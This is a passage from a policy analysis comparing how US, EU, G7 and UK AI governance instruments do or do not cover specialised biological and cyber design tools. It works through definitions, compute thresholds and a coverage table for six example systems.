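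Hopkins proposes two ways for the Commission to cover large biological models without changing the law. The first is to clarify that "language" includes the language of proteins and DNA. The criterion does not specify human language, and she notes that the guidelines' examples, some of which refer to natural language, are not exhaustive. Nvidia has used the phrase "language of life" in describing Evo 2. If the Commission accepted this reading, the largest ESM3 model would meet both parts of the criterion.

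Treating protein sequences as "language" is a strained interpretation of the guidelines, although the comparison is common in biology and has some technical basis, since ESM3 learns from sequences of amino acids much as a chatbot learns from sequences of words. The Commission explains that it chose language because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that no other modality confers such a wide range of capabilities. It also mentions speech as a type of audio, which suggests that it means human language. A meaning loose enough to include protein sequences could also include chess notation, which has rules too, yet the Commission gives a model trained to play chess as an example of one that is out of scope.

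This route would also miss smaller models. The open ESM3 was trained with fewer than 10^23 operations, so it would not meet the criterion even if protein sequences counted as language.

Hopkins's second route relies on an exception in the guidelines. A model that does not meet the criterion is still general-purpose if, "exceptionally", it displays significant generality and competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks. She argues that ESM3 qualifies because it stores biological knowledge and reasons across sequence, structure and function. These are close to the abilities the Commission associates with generality.

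This is the stronger argument, mainly because it rests on the conditions in the Act and could apply to a model of any size. The obvious objection is that predicting a protein's shape and designing a protein with that shape are two parts of one task. Biologists treat them as different problems, which until recently needed different tools, but a lawyer comparing ESM3 with a chatbot that can draft a contract, write software and explain a poem may see a single narrow field. The Act does not make clear which comparison to use.

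Hopkins suggests that even narrow biological models could qualify as general-purpose if people can easily combine them, for example by passing a viral genome from one model to another that predicts virulence. The risk from such combinations may be real, but the legal argument is weak. Article 3(63) treats integration into other systems as a separate condition, and a model must also display generality. If usefulness in combination were enough, the other two conditions would be redundant.

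She would prefer general guidance on biological models over case-by-case decisions, which could be inconsistent and might miss models that nobody brings to the Commission's attention. In reply to the worry about slowing useful research, she points to the research exemption and notes that only the most powerful models would face the strictest duties.

### The case for designating ESM3

In a May 2026 paper, Qureshi and colleagues conclude that ESM3 is not meaningfully regulated, and they think it should be. To show why, they divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier: designing the agent, learning from tests, building it and turning it into a weapon.

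They acknowledge that the ratings are their own judgements from ESM3's documentation, that they ran no experiments, and that the scheme compresses practical obstacles such as laboratory access into a single step. The analysis shows plausible ways the model could help an attacker, but not how much it would help.

They blame the gap partly on the Act and partly on the guidelines. Their reading of the guidelines is mostly convincing, but they overstate a few points. They find that ESM3 closely matches the guidelines' examples of out-of-scope models, including one trained to model weather or "physical systems". However, those examples describe models trained for one specific purpose, and ESM3's range of tasks is in dispute. They also write that ESM3 never receives human-language input, although they explained earlier that users can prompt it with keywords for a protein's function. A fixed set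 of keywords is far from conversation, so the language argument still fails, but ESM3 is less separate from human language than they suggest.

The paper proposes four remedies, which the EU could combine:

- **Designation.** The Commission could treat ESM3 as general-purpose under Article 3(63) and then designate it as having systemic risk. The authors consider this the easiest short-term option.
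- **New guidelines.** The Commission could drop the language requirement, add an exception to it, or recognise generality within a single domain.
- **An amendment.** Legislators could allow the Commission to designate a model under Annex XIII whether or not it is general-purpose.
- **Other laws.** The EU could add biological models to its export controls on dual-use goods, or write requirements into its planned biotechnology law.

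Designation would be quick, but the Commission would have to show that ESM3's capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced general-purpose models, and the evidence so far is thin. The provider could also cite the Commission's own guidelines to contest the designation, so the proposal sensibly includes revising them as well.

New guidelines would remove that contradiction, but they could not change Article 3(63). They might cover ESM3 and Evo 2, which perform many tasks, but not a small model that did one dangerous thing well. Only the amendment would deal directly with specialised hazardous systems, because it would allow a model to be classed as dangerous without being general-purpose. It would also be the slowest of the changes to the AI Act. Export controls are designed to stop goods and software leaving the EU and generally do not apply to software already in the public domain,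 so they would do little about a model that anyone can download.

### Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 and after

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), became law in July 2026, within weeks of the paper. It made dozens of changes to the AI Act, but none altered the position of ESM3. It did not change the research exemption, the definition of a general-purpose AI model, the rules on systemic risk or the criteria in Annex XIII.

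They also left the list of high-risk uses in Annex III unchanged but postponed the main duties for systems on it from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The duties for high-risk systems under product safety law now apply from 2 August 2028. A narrower definition of "safety component" makes it even less likely that a scientific design tool would count as high-risk.

One amendment shows that the EU can regulate a specialised system by its harmful output. From 2 December 2026 the Act prohibits AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. For providers, the ban applies if the system is intended to generate such material, or if such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. It does not depend on how general the system is or how much computation was used to train it. The legislators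 did not extend the ban to weapons. The same structure could in principle cover software that designs toxins, although a dangerous protein is much harder to recognise than a prohibited image.

The Commission does not appear to have issued later guidance that brings biological models within the definition, so the July 2025 criterion still stands. If the Commission changed its view, the rules would still be delayed for the models under debate, because providers of general-purpose AI models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. ESM3 came out in June 2024.

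## The UK summit's inclusion of narrow AI and why it stood out

The UK held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, while EU negotiators were still arguing over general-purpose models. The summit produced neither a law nor a code of conduct. Unlike the drafters of the other four instruments, the UK government named narrow AI as a possible source of severe risk and explicitly put some of it in scope. The wording is brief and varies between the summit papers, and the meeting dealt almost entirely with large general-purpose models.

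### The summit introduction

The UK government first published its *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) on 26 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*. The summit would focus on certain types of AI because of the risks they might pose. The government thought these risks could come from AI's most dangerous capabilities, which it located at the frontier of general-purpose AI and also, "in some cases", in "specific narrow AI which can hold potentially dangerous capabilities".

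Under this sentence, a narrow system qualifies if it has a potentially dangerous capability, regardless of its size, its training computation or how it performs against other systems. A molecule generator that can propose nerve agents would be in scope even if it ran on a laptop.

The drawback is that someone has to decide which capabilities are dangerous, and the government did not say who would do so or how severe the danger had to be. It promised work to identify the frontier of AI development, but mentioned no similar work to find dangerous narrow systems. It also expected the category to be small, writing later in the introduction that the harms it had in mind would mostly arise at the frontier, and only "in a small number of cases through very specific narrow systems".

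The government said it considered narrow AI because nobody could know "how narrow or general the riskiest AI systems of the future will be" and because general AI might create risks by using narrow AI as a tool.

The argument from uncertainty is a good one, because if a government doesn't know what kind of system will turn out to be dangerous, a scope that covers only one kind may miss the worst cases. The European Parliament had taken almost the opposite view in June, when it left out narrower models partly because it thought them more predictable. But the UK argued from future risks, and in 2023 it could have made a stronger argument from present ones. Researchers had already used a drug-discovery system to generate known chemical weapons, an experiment the introduction does not mention.

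A person who does not know how to run a specialised protein-design program might ask a chatbot to run it for them. Because the chatbot would make the program's biological capabilities easier to use, testing either one alone could understate the risk.

### Two uses of the term "narrow AI"

The same paragraph of the introduction also uses "narrow AI" confusingly. The UK government wrote that it would be important to consider frontier AI alongside "the risks of this technology in use cases", and that it sometimes called this narrow AI. Taken literally, a general-purpose chatbot that an employer uses only to screen job applicants would be narrow AI. An earlier PDF of the introduction has "certain use cases", which is slightly clearer but has the same problem.

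The glossary gives the term its ordinary meaning, which fits the scope sentence better than the looser usage does. Only the ordinary meaning makes sense of narrow AI as a tool for general AI, which requires two separate systems. The looser usage therefore does not remove specialised systems from the scope, but it suggests the drafters had not thought very hard about the category.

In the PDF's glossary, what a narrow system learns does not automatically transfer "to a wide variety of tasks", but the web version, which the government updated on 31 October, omits those words, so the knowledge does not automatically transfer at all. Evo 2 would fit the PDF's definition more easily, because what it learns from DNA carries over to several other tasks in biology but not to tasks in general. The omission was probably an editing slip, since the same entry is also missing the verb "is".

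### The clause in the Bletchley Declaration

On 1 November, 28 countries and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). They stated that particular safety risks arise at the "frontier" of AI, by which they meant highly capable general-purpose models with a broad range of uses, "as well as relevant specific narrow AI that could exhibit capabilities that cause harm". The clause on narrow AI is set between dashes, and the sentence then ends with "which match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models".

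It is unclear whether those final words also limit the narrow systems. If they do, a narrow system has to be both harmful and among the most advanced to be covered.

The punctuation suggests that "match or exceed" does not apply to narrow AI. A reader can normally remove the words between a pair of dashes without changing the rest of the sentence. Without them, this sentence is almost identical to the summit introduction's definition of frontier AI, where "match or exceed" applied only to general-purpose models. The drafters seem to have taken that definition and inserted narrow AI in the middle.

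The other reading has some support, because "as well as" joins the narrow systems to the general-purpose models, and a description that follows both can apply to both. The UK government also used a "match or exceed" test for narrow AI three months later, in its plans for domestic regulation. But that document had a different purpose, and it is weak evidence of what the other 27 countries and the EU had agreed to.

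If the limit does apply, its meaning depends on how narrow systems are compared with other models. No narrow system could match GPT-4's overall abilities, so the clause would cover nothing if that were the comparison. It would make more sense to compare a narrow system with the best models at its own task. The clause would then cover a leading protein-design model but not an older one that was just as dangerous.

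The reading without the limit seems better, mainly because of the dashes and the earlier definition. Nobody has had to settle the question because no legal duty depends on it.

The declaration appears to count dangerous narrow systems as part of frontier AI, whereas the introduction lists them alongside it. Later in the declaration, the countries affirm that those developing "frontier AI capabilities" have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing. If frontier AI includes dangerous narrow AI, the developer of a model that can design toxins shares that responsibility.

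On its own, "capabilities that cause harm" would cover even a biased recruitment tool. The word "relevant" presumably narrows the phrase, although the declaration does not define it. The surrounding text is a better guide, because it records the countries' particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about harm that could be serious or even catastrophic.

### How the UK wording differed from the other instruments

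The most obvious difference is that the UK government explicitly included narrow AI, whereas Anderljung and colleagues had explicitly excluded narrow models in *Frontier AI Regulation*. The law firm Bristows, in *The AI Safety Summit and Frontier AI* (2023), traced much of the summit's focus to that paper. If Bristows was right, the UK adopted the paper's main idea without its exclusion. The government said only that its definition of frontier AI built on several existing ones from companies and civil society.

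The US executive order arguably also covered specialised systems, because it set a lower reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. That provision was more practical than the UK's, since developers could check their models against a numerical threshold. But it covered only large models trained on one kind of data, while the UK clause could apply to a chemical model or a specialised hacking tool of any size.

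Under the UK introduction, a dangerous capability could bring a narrow system into scope by itself. In the executive order, danger was one of five conditions that a dual-use foundation model had to meet. In the White House commitments and the G7 code, it appeared mainly in a list of hazards for systems already in scope.

The third difference is who agreed to the declaration. China was one of the 28 countries that did, but it had no part in the other four instruments, which came from the United States, the G7 and the EU. In *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, Michael Frank of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, lists nine countries at the summit that were not members of the G7, the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI: China, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Ukraine and the United Arab Emirates. New Zealand joined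 the declaration in October 2024.

This breadth makes the clause notable as a diplomatic text, but it is weak evidence of what each country thought about narrow AI. A country can accept a declaration without having strong views on one clause, and the summit papers do not record who proposed this one or whether anyone objected.

### The discussion paper and AlphaFold

A week before the summit, the UK government published *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. The paper leaves out "powerful narrow AI systems like AlphaGo, AlphaFold or DALL·E 3" on the grounds that they cannot perform as wide a variety of tasks. AlphaGo is a DeepMind program that plays the board game Go.

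Allen & Overy's *The UK's AI Safety Summit shows there is work to do* took this to mean that such systems were outside the scope of the summit. That is a misreading, although an understandable one. The sentence describes what the paper covers, and just above it is a diagram of what the summit covers:

| | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow AI | systems with dangerous capabilities, such as models for bioengineering | low-risk systems |
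| General models | frontier AI, such as the most advanced language models | foundation models below the frontier |

The example of bioengineering models is the best evidence that the government had biological design tools in mind. AlphaFold could therefore be within the summit's scope if it was dangerous enough, even though the paper written to inform the summit did not cover it.

The diagram also shows that the government included narrow systems if they were dangerous, but general models only if they were at the frontier. A general model below the frontier was out of scope even if someone had adapted it to help with weapons.

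The paper did not fully keep to its own exclusion. Its section on misuse noted that people could combine frontier AI with biological design tools such as AlphaFold 2 and RFDiffusion, a model that designs proteins. These tools could already generate new proteins with single, simple functions and help to engineer biological agents with several desired properties. Developers often released them as open source, which made safeguards difficult. The paper added that frontier AI could instruct specialised systems and make them easier to use, which gives some support to the introduction's point about tools.

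This is the most detailed treatment of specialised hazardous systems in the main summit papers, and it is one paragraph long. It also has little official weight, because the government described the paper as a contribution to discussion, not a statement of its policy.

Like Allen & Overy, other specialist readers overlooked narrow AI. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the summit would focus only on frontier AI. Bristows quoted the definition of frontier AI but not the sentence on dangerous narrow systems, and CSIS described the scope as foundation models at the research frontier. If specialist readers missed the inclusion of narrow AI, developers of biological tools probably did too.

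### What the summit did about narrow AI

Their mistake had little practical effect, because the summit did almost nothing about narrow AI. None of the five objectives in the introduction mentions narrow systems. Three refer to frontier AI, and the other two concern safety research and using AI for good.

The first day consisted of eight roundtables, whose conclusions appear in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). The roundtable on misuse discussed biological and chemical weapons, but considered only the risk from general-purpose models. Its participants concluded that GPT-4 and similar systems made it slightly easier for less sophisticated attackers to design such weapons. None of the eight summaries discusses biological design tools. The closest any comes is a remark in the summary on unpredictable advances that frontier models will be able to connect to other systems and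 so become more capable.

The agreements from the second day were similar. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), governments and frontier AI companies agreed on a plan to test the next generation of models. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, had published their safety policies before the summit. They were essentially the same seven that had signed the first White House commitments.

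The countries also agreed to support a scientific report on AI risks, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) gives it a "narrowly defined scope" of frontier AI models. The report would also have had to consider dangerous narrow systems if "frontier" meant what it does in the declaration. But the announcement does not mention them, and the government seems to have returned to the term's ordinary meaning within a day.

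The Bletchley summit created no legal duties. In the declaration, the countries "resolve" to cooperate and "encourage" developers to be open about their plans for managing harmful capabilities. The passage on strong responsibility sets no standard, deadline or penalty. Several participants suggested that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal basis, but they left that for later meetings.

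### Explanations for the wider wording

The recorded reasons for including narrow AI are the two given in the introduction: uncertainty about future systems and the use of narrow AI as a tool. The government focused the summit on misuse, such as biological attacks and cyberattacks, and on loss of control over advanced systems. It left wider harms, such as bias, misinformation and mass automation, to national governments and existing forums such as the OECD, the Council of Europe and the G7's Hiroshima process.

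The government did not say that these choices led it to include narrow AI, but they plausibly did. A summit about biological attacks could hardly exclude biological design tools. Concern about loss of control explains the inclusion much less, because a model that only designs proteins seems unlikely to escape human oversight.

Leaving the wider harms to others may also have helped the government include narrow AI while keeping the agenda short. If the summit had covered every harm from AI, adding narrow systems would have brought in recruitment software, medical diagnosis and much else.

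A more cynical explanation is that the statement was easy to widen because it imposed no duties. The clause on narrow AI did not require any company to test a model or any regulator to decide what "relevant" meant. This is an inference, since the government gave no such reason, but it is consistent with the government's later plans for binding rules, which were aimed only at general-purpose models.

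The White House commitments and the G7 code were voluntary, like the summit's declaration, but neither named narrow AI. Both asked companies to take specific steps, so widening them would have been somewhat harder than widening the declaration, though not much harder. The declaration imposed no duties, which probably better explains why nobody needed to resist the narrow AI clause than why someone wrote it.

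The subject may also have made agreement easier. Frank expected the countries present to have little difficulty agreeing on preventing dangerous biological agents because, he wrote, all of them were parties to the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons. The great majority were, but Israel has never joined.

Most likely, the government was unsure where the danger would come from and was already thinking about biological misuse, so it could include narrow AI with almost no downside. Only the uncertainty is documented as a reason for the wording.

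### "Highly capable narrow AI" in 2024 and after

The UK kept the category in its plans for regulation but gave it a different meaning. *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, the government's consultation response of 6 February 2024, defines "highly capable narrow AI" as foundation models that perform a narrow set of tasks, normally within one field such as biology, and that match or exceed today's most advanced models.

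The definition no longer includes danger, so a leading protein model could qualify even if it was harmless. A small molecule generator might not qualify because it was not a foundation model, although elsewhere in the response the government gave the example of someone maliciously using a drug-discovery model to create harmful compounds.

The government argued for future binding duties only on developers of the most capable general-purpose systems. It argued that these developers' legal responsibilities were the least clear, whereas narrow systems were more likely to come under an existing regulator. It accepted that narrow systems with dangerous capabilities might need different measures and promised to keep gathering evidence.

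That argument is reasonable for a system that diagnoses disease, because a medical regulator can examine the product. It is less convincing for software that designs toxins, and the government did not identify a regulator for it. Anderljung and colleagues had made a similar assumption, but they at least called for new law to fill any gaps.

Three days later the UK's new AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models but is not a regulator, again linked narrow AI to danger. In its approach to evaluations, the AI Safety Institute (2024) treated "highly capable narrow AI models that could cause harm in specific domains" as advanced AI. It also planned to test for chemical and biological misuse. This could have given the summit's wording some practical effect. But the institute chose models partly by their training computation, which would tend to give small specialised models lower priority,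 and its published examples were about language and image models.

The wording did not last in the summit series. In May 2024 companies signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which define frontier AI as general-purpose models or systems and omit narrow AI. The British government that hosted the Bletchley summit left office that July without introducing binding rules for either category.

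In the UK government's interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio's group did not address the risks of narrow AI, citing limited time. But they counted a model as general-purpose if it could perform a wide variety of tasks within one domain, "like structural biology". The protein model ESM3 could meet that definition, although it probably fails the European Commission's later criterion. The group then focused only on models at least as capable as the most advanced general-purpose AI, such as GPT-4 Turbo, so a protein model could be general-purpose and still fall outside the report's focus.

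*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) shows that the series still focuses on general-purpose AI. The series has also considered specialised tools. *International AI Safety Report 2026: Global Risks and Governance Implications* (Fattahi, 2026) lists among its critical findings that 23% of high-performing biological AI tools have potential for misuse.

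## The same systems tested against all five instruments

The UK papers stood out for naming narrow AI, but an instrument can cover a system without naming its type, or name the type without calling for any action. Testing the same six systems against each scope provision shows which word or number determines whether a system is covered.

Three of the systems are familiar: MegaSyn, the small toxic-molecule generator; AlphaFold 2; and a protein generator the size of the largest ESM3, with about 10^24 training operations. The fourth is a hypothetical tool that only finds flaws in software and writes code to exploit them. Suppose it has 7 billion parameters and its developer trained it on a trillion tokens of source code. Its training computation is then

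6 × (7 × 10^9) × 10^12 ≈ 4.2 × 10^22

The fifth is an image generator that outperforms every earlier one, and the sixth is a large language model somewhat more capable than GPT-4.

The test uses the wording in place at the end of 2023, including the July version of the White House commitments and the December draft of the EU AI Act, which legislators had not yet formally adopted. The test treats each developer as one the instrument addresses. Otherwise, the White House commitments would exclude MegaSyn simply because Collaborations Pharmaceuticals never signed them. Under the executive order, "covered" means a company would have to report on the model. "Unclear" means two reasonable readings give different answers.

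| System | White House, July | Executive order | G7 code | EU AI Act | UK summit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic-molecule generator | Not covered: "overall more powerful" | Not covered: 10^26 | Unclear: "most advanced" | Not covered: "wide range" of tasks | Covered: "dangerous capabilities" |
| AlphaFold 2 | Not covered: "generative" | Not covered: 10^23 | Unclear: "most advanced" | Not covered: "wide range" of tasks | Unclear: "dangerous capabilities" |
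| Protein generator | Unclear: "overall" | Unclear: over 10^23, but "broad data" doubtful | Unclear: "most advanced" | Unclear: "wide range" of tasks | Covered: "bioengineering" |
| Software-flaw finder | Not covered: "overall more powerful" | Not covered: 10^26 | Unclear: "most advanced" | Not covered: "wide range" of tasks | Covered: "dangerous capabilities" |
| Image generator | Covered: "DALL-E 2" | Not covered: 10^26 | Covered: "generative AI systems" | Unclear: "wide range" of tasks | Not covered: "low risk" |
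| Language model better than GPT-4 | Covered: "overall more powerful" | Unclear: 10^26 | Covered: "most advanced" | Covered: "wide range" of tasks | Covered: "match or exceed" |

Outside the UK column, no instrument clearly covers any of the first four systems. Of the 16 cells for those systems in the other four columns, nine are "not covered" and seven are "unclear". Four of the five instruments clearly cover the language model.

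### Cells that need explaining

The language model almost certainly meets the executive order's definition of a dual-use foundation model, but its developer has to report only if training took more than 10^26 operations. In CNAS's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), Paul Scharre cites leaked information that training GPT-4 took around 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. Officials had said they chose the threshold to capture future systems but not existing ones. Scharre also wrote that the computation used to train large models was doubling roughly every ten months. At that rate, a fivefold increase takes about 23 months.

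The order was stricter on biology in this respect. A protein generator of ESM3's size exceeds the order's threshold for biological models with about a twentieth of the computation that Scharre gives for GPT-4.

The proposed computation threshold also changed during the EU negotiations. In the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note dated 28 November, the Council presidency proposed to presume high-impact capabilities above 10^26 operations. Eight days later, the draft set the threshold at 10^25. On Scharre's figure, GPT-4 lies between the two, so the change would have brought it into the stricter tier. Neither threshold affects the first five systems in the table. The November draft also presumed high-impact capabilities for models available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU, a test that a specialised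 laboratory tool would probably not have met either.

Four of the five instruments leave open much the same question about the protein generator, namely whether excellence or breadth within one field is enough for coverage. Of these, the executive order comes closest to covering it because it has a separate biological threshold. The UK case is clearer because the summit's scope diagram mentions bioengineering models, although a developer could still argue that a particular protein generator is not dangerous.

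AlphaFold 2 is harder to place under the UK wording because it predicts protein shapes and does not propose new proteins. *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, nevertheless gives AlphaFold as an example of a tool that someone could exploit to design pathogens or toxins. The UK wording set no level of danger, so it could be read to include or exclude AlphaFold 2.

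The July commitments are harder to apply to the software-flaw finder than to the protein generator. The White House compared image generators with other image generators, so protein generators could arguably be compared with each other. That argument is weaker for the software-flaw finder because GPT-4 and the other language models that the White House listed also write code. The natural comparison is with those models, and a tool that only finds flaws would be less powerful than they are.

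The same tool matches a danger listed in the executive order almost word for word: cyber operations carried out through "automated vulnerability discovery and exploitation" (Federal Register, 2023). But the tool has too few parameters to meet the order's definition, and its training took about 1/2,400 of the threshold of 10^26 operations. The order sets a lower threshold for biology models but not for cyber models. With ten times the parameters and ten times the data, training the tool would take 4.2 × 10^24 operations, still about 4% of the threshold.

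The White House and the UK government treated image generators differently. In July, the White House named DALL-E 2 as a benchmark. Three months later, the UK government listed its successor, DALL-E 3, as narrow AI alongside AlphaFold. The table lists image generators as low-risk under the UK wording because the government left misinformation to other forums, but someone worried about forged evidence might disagree.

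Under the September version of the White House commitments, whether an image generator was covered depended on who built it, because a new model was compared with the company's own best model. The White House list of new signatories includes Stability AI, a company known for image generation. Its next image model would probably have been in scope. A company that also made a leading language model could argue that its new image generator was less powerful overall and therefore out of scope.

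In the EU, the announcement of the deal between the European Parliament and the Council described foundation models as systems able to perform many tasks, "such as generating video, text, images". A model that makes only images does only one of these tasks, but the Commission's 2025 guidelines later favoured covering such models. The Commission reasoned that image models produce a wide range of visual outputs and so can serve many distinct tasks, according to the text reproduced by Lenhart, Adams and colleagues in their comparison of legal definitions of AI models for the policy group Aspen Digital. A similar argument would fit a protein generator, which can propose enzymes, antibodies or fluorescent markers, but the Commission did not extend its argument to proteins.

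### A molecule generator below every threshold

Nobody appears to have published MegaSyn's training computation, but a generous guess for a small molecule generator is enough to make the point. With 100 million parameters and 10 billion training tokens, the usual formula gives

6 × 10^8 × 10^10 = 6 × 10^18

The lowest threshold of 2023, 10^23 operations, is about 17,000 times higher than this guess and would not apply to a chemical model anyway. The EU's 10^25 is 1.7 million times higher, and the executive order's general threshold is 17 million times higher. The guess could be wrong by a factor of a thousand without changing any of the results.

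Lowering the thresholds would not have been practical. A single modern AI chip working at 10^14 operations per second could complete 6 × 10^18 operations in about 17 hours. A threshold low enough to cover such a generator by computation alone would also cover students' overnight projects, nearly all of which are harmless.

Tim Fist of CNAS thought the biological threshold was meant to capture narrower models, which made sense to him because someone could clearly use such models to cause serious harm in the near term. He gave the MegaSyn experiment as an example, but the threshold would not have covered that system because of both its data and its size. Fist was right that the drafters had gone beyond general-purpose models, but his example shows that they covered little of the specialised category.

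### Matching the danger but missing the scope

The hazard lists describe specialised systems much better than the scope provisions do. Both the July White House commitments and the G7 code list chemical and biological weapons first and cyberattacks second. MegaSyn matches the first item and the software-flaw finder matches the second, but the White House commitments exclude both systems, and the G7 code covers them only if they count as among the most advanced systems. The image generator has no obvious use in designing a weapon, but it falls more clearly within the scope of both instruments than MegaSyn or the software-flaw finder.

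Of the five instruments, the EU draft tied danger most closely to general-purpose models. In its November note, the Council of the EU defined a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", and included risks to public health and national security. Under that definition, a dangerous pathogen design could be a systemic risk only if a general-purpose model had produced it. The final Act kept the phrase, which Lenhart and colleagues call vague. Older and simpler systems also cause harms such as discrimination, they argue, so it is hard to know which risks are specific to the most capable general models. The same difficulty arises with toxins, because a small molecule generator might also help someone design them.

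Part of the explanation may be that drafters reused hazard lists more readily than scope provisions. In the July document, the White House said it would work with allies on an international code of conduct. When the G7 code appeared, Inflection AI's *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* described it as building on the July commitments and extending them beyond the United States. Inflection was a participant, having signed those commitments, but it also had an interest in consistent rules. The two hazard lists have similar wording, which supports its account, while the scope provisions are much less alike.

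A likely reason, though no drafter appears to have given it, is that adding a danger to a list is easy when the list applies only to systems already in scope, whereas adding a type of system means there are more people to regulate or persuade.

### Naming, covering and attaching a duty

A document can name narrow AI by mentioning specialised systems, cover a system by including it in its scope, and attach a duty by recording that someone must do something about the system or has promised to. Commentators often treat these as the same thing. The UK summit named and covered narrow AI but attached no duty to it. The executive order attached duties to a few models without using the term "narrow AI".

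| Instrument | Names narrow AI? | Covers specialised hazardous systems in principle? | Duty on their developers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | No, though it lists image generation separately | Doubtful | Voluntary promises, for models in scope |
| Executive order | Not by that term, but refers to models trained on biological data | Probably, for large models trained on biological sequences | Binding reports for those models |
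| G7 code | No | Arguably, for the leading ones | Voluntary testing and other actions |
| EU AI Act, December 2023 | Not as a source of severe risk | Doubtful for large biological models, no for most others | Binding, but only for what the Act covers |
| UK summit | Yes | Yes, if dangerous | None |

The gap in the EU row concerns only specialised hazardous systems, which the Act's high-risk rules almost certainly do not cover. The Act does regulate plenty of ordinary narrow AI. For example, providers of software that screens job applicants have binding duties under the high-risk rules.

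The executive order also gave duties to federal agencies. Section 4.4 required them to study AI models that might help with CBRN weapons, and another provision told the Commerce Department to begin work on benchmarks for harmful capabilities, with cybersecurity and biosecurity as its examples. Neither duty depended on a model's size. The order therefore required the government to learn about systems like MegaSyn and the software-flaw finder, but it did not require their developers to report anything.

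This distinction explains why published comparisons can seem to contradict each other. Halstead's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* compares the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU by what they required of developers. On that measure, the American order ranks ahead and the UK ranks near the bottom, because the UK had introduced no regulatory requirements aimed at biological tools, not even reporting. Ranking the same governments by the breadth of their wording would put the UK first. That ranking would also be correct, but it wouldn't show what developers had to do.

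Halstead's conclusion about the EU is much the same as the table's. Halstead states in the main text that the AI Act does not cover biological tools, but in the appendix calls it unclear whether the general-purpose definition could apply to some of them. Halstead also notes there that some potentially risky tools do not perform a wide range of even biological tasks, so even a generous reading of the definition would exclude them. A future model that combined a language model with a biological tool would be covered.

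The American duty covered few models in practice. Halstead's appendix lists three publicly known models that appeared to exceed 10^23 operations: xTrimoPGLM-100B, ESM3 and Galactica. The main text suggests that the threshold may have applied to only one existing model. Halstead does not explain the difference, but a model also had to be trained primarily on biological sequences, and Galactica, a language model for science, may not have been.

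Neither Halstead nor Lenhart and colleagues compare all five instruments. The Aspen Digital comparison covers the EU definition and guidelines, the executive order and a later Californian law, but not the White House commitments, the G7 code or the summit papers. The closest to a running comparison from 2023 is Fist's commentary for CNAS, which covered the July commitments and then the executive order.

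### Why the scope provisions differed

The intended audience accounts for some of the differences. The White House negotiated its first commitments with seven companies, most of them known for language models, and described the kind of product they were competing to build. Moulange and colleagues write that biological tools are made by academic and start-up laboratories around the world, which they expect to agree on good practice more slowly than the seven companies. They also give a reported training cost of $63 million for GPT-4, about 6,300 times their estimate for RoseTTAFold, a biological tool.

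Matt Clifford, the British prime minister's representative for the summit, also described its subject in terms of large developers. Asked in *What does the future of AI look like?* whether the government was discouraging start-ups, he replied that the summit concerned frontier AI, which a small number of companies with enormous resources were building. He thought that companies whose systems had potentially dangerous capabilities should face more scrutiny. That is close to the summit's test for narrow AI, but he did not mention narrow AI in that part of his answer. The Bletchley Declaration, by contrast, was an agreement among states and did not have to distinguish between laboratories, which probably made it easier to include narrow AI.

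The G7 code's intended audience cannot fully explain why it doesn't mention specialised biological tools. The code was open to universities and public bodies, which build many of these tools, but it mentioned only foundation models and generative AI. Habuka and Socol de la Osa's *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* describes the wider G7 framework as a way to promote human-centred design, individual rights and trust. Those aims apply to almost any AI system, so they give a drafter little reason to single out protein models.

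The executive order and the EU AI Act are the only two of the five instruments with binding duties for developers, and also the only two with computation thresholds. A company that may face a penalty needs to know beforehand whether a rule applies to it, and computation is easy to count. Both instruments' drafters probably wanted a test that companies could apply in advance, although the correlation between legal force and computation thresholds rests on only five documents.

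No comparable measure of danger existed for biological tools. Moulange and colleagues thought a principal challenge was to work out which properties of a tool go with risk. They called for a precise definition of a "biological design tool of concern". They suggested American research policy as a model because it lists worrying experiments, such as changing which hosts a pathogen can infect, whatever technology the researchers use. Such a definition could have covered small models, but it would have needed expert judgement in every doubtful case.

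The duties themselves suited language models better than biological tools. A red-teamer can ask a chatbot for weapons information that experts already have and see whether it answers. Halstead argues that testing a biological tool may require finding out whether it can design something new, such as a more dangerous virus. A successful design would create the information the test was meant to guard against, and checking it might require making the virus. Halstead would start instead with regular government reviews of published research, kept confidential because even a summary could draw attention to dangerous work. These problems are a better reason to give biological tools a different duty from chatbots than to exempt them altogether.

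Binding force did not by itself make an instrument narrower. The executive order was more definite about large biological models than the voluntary commitments or the G7 code were, because its drafters set a second numerical threshold for DNA and protein sequence data. They could do so only where a number was available, which may be why the order has nothing similar for toxic molecules.

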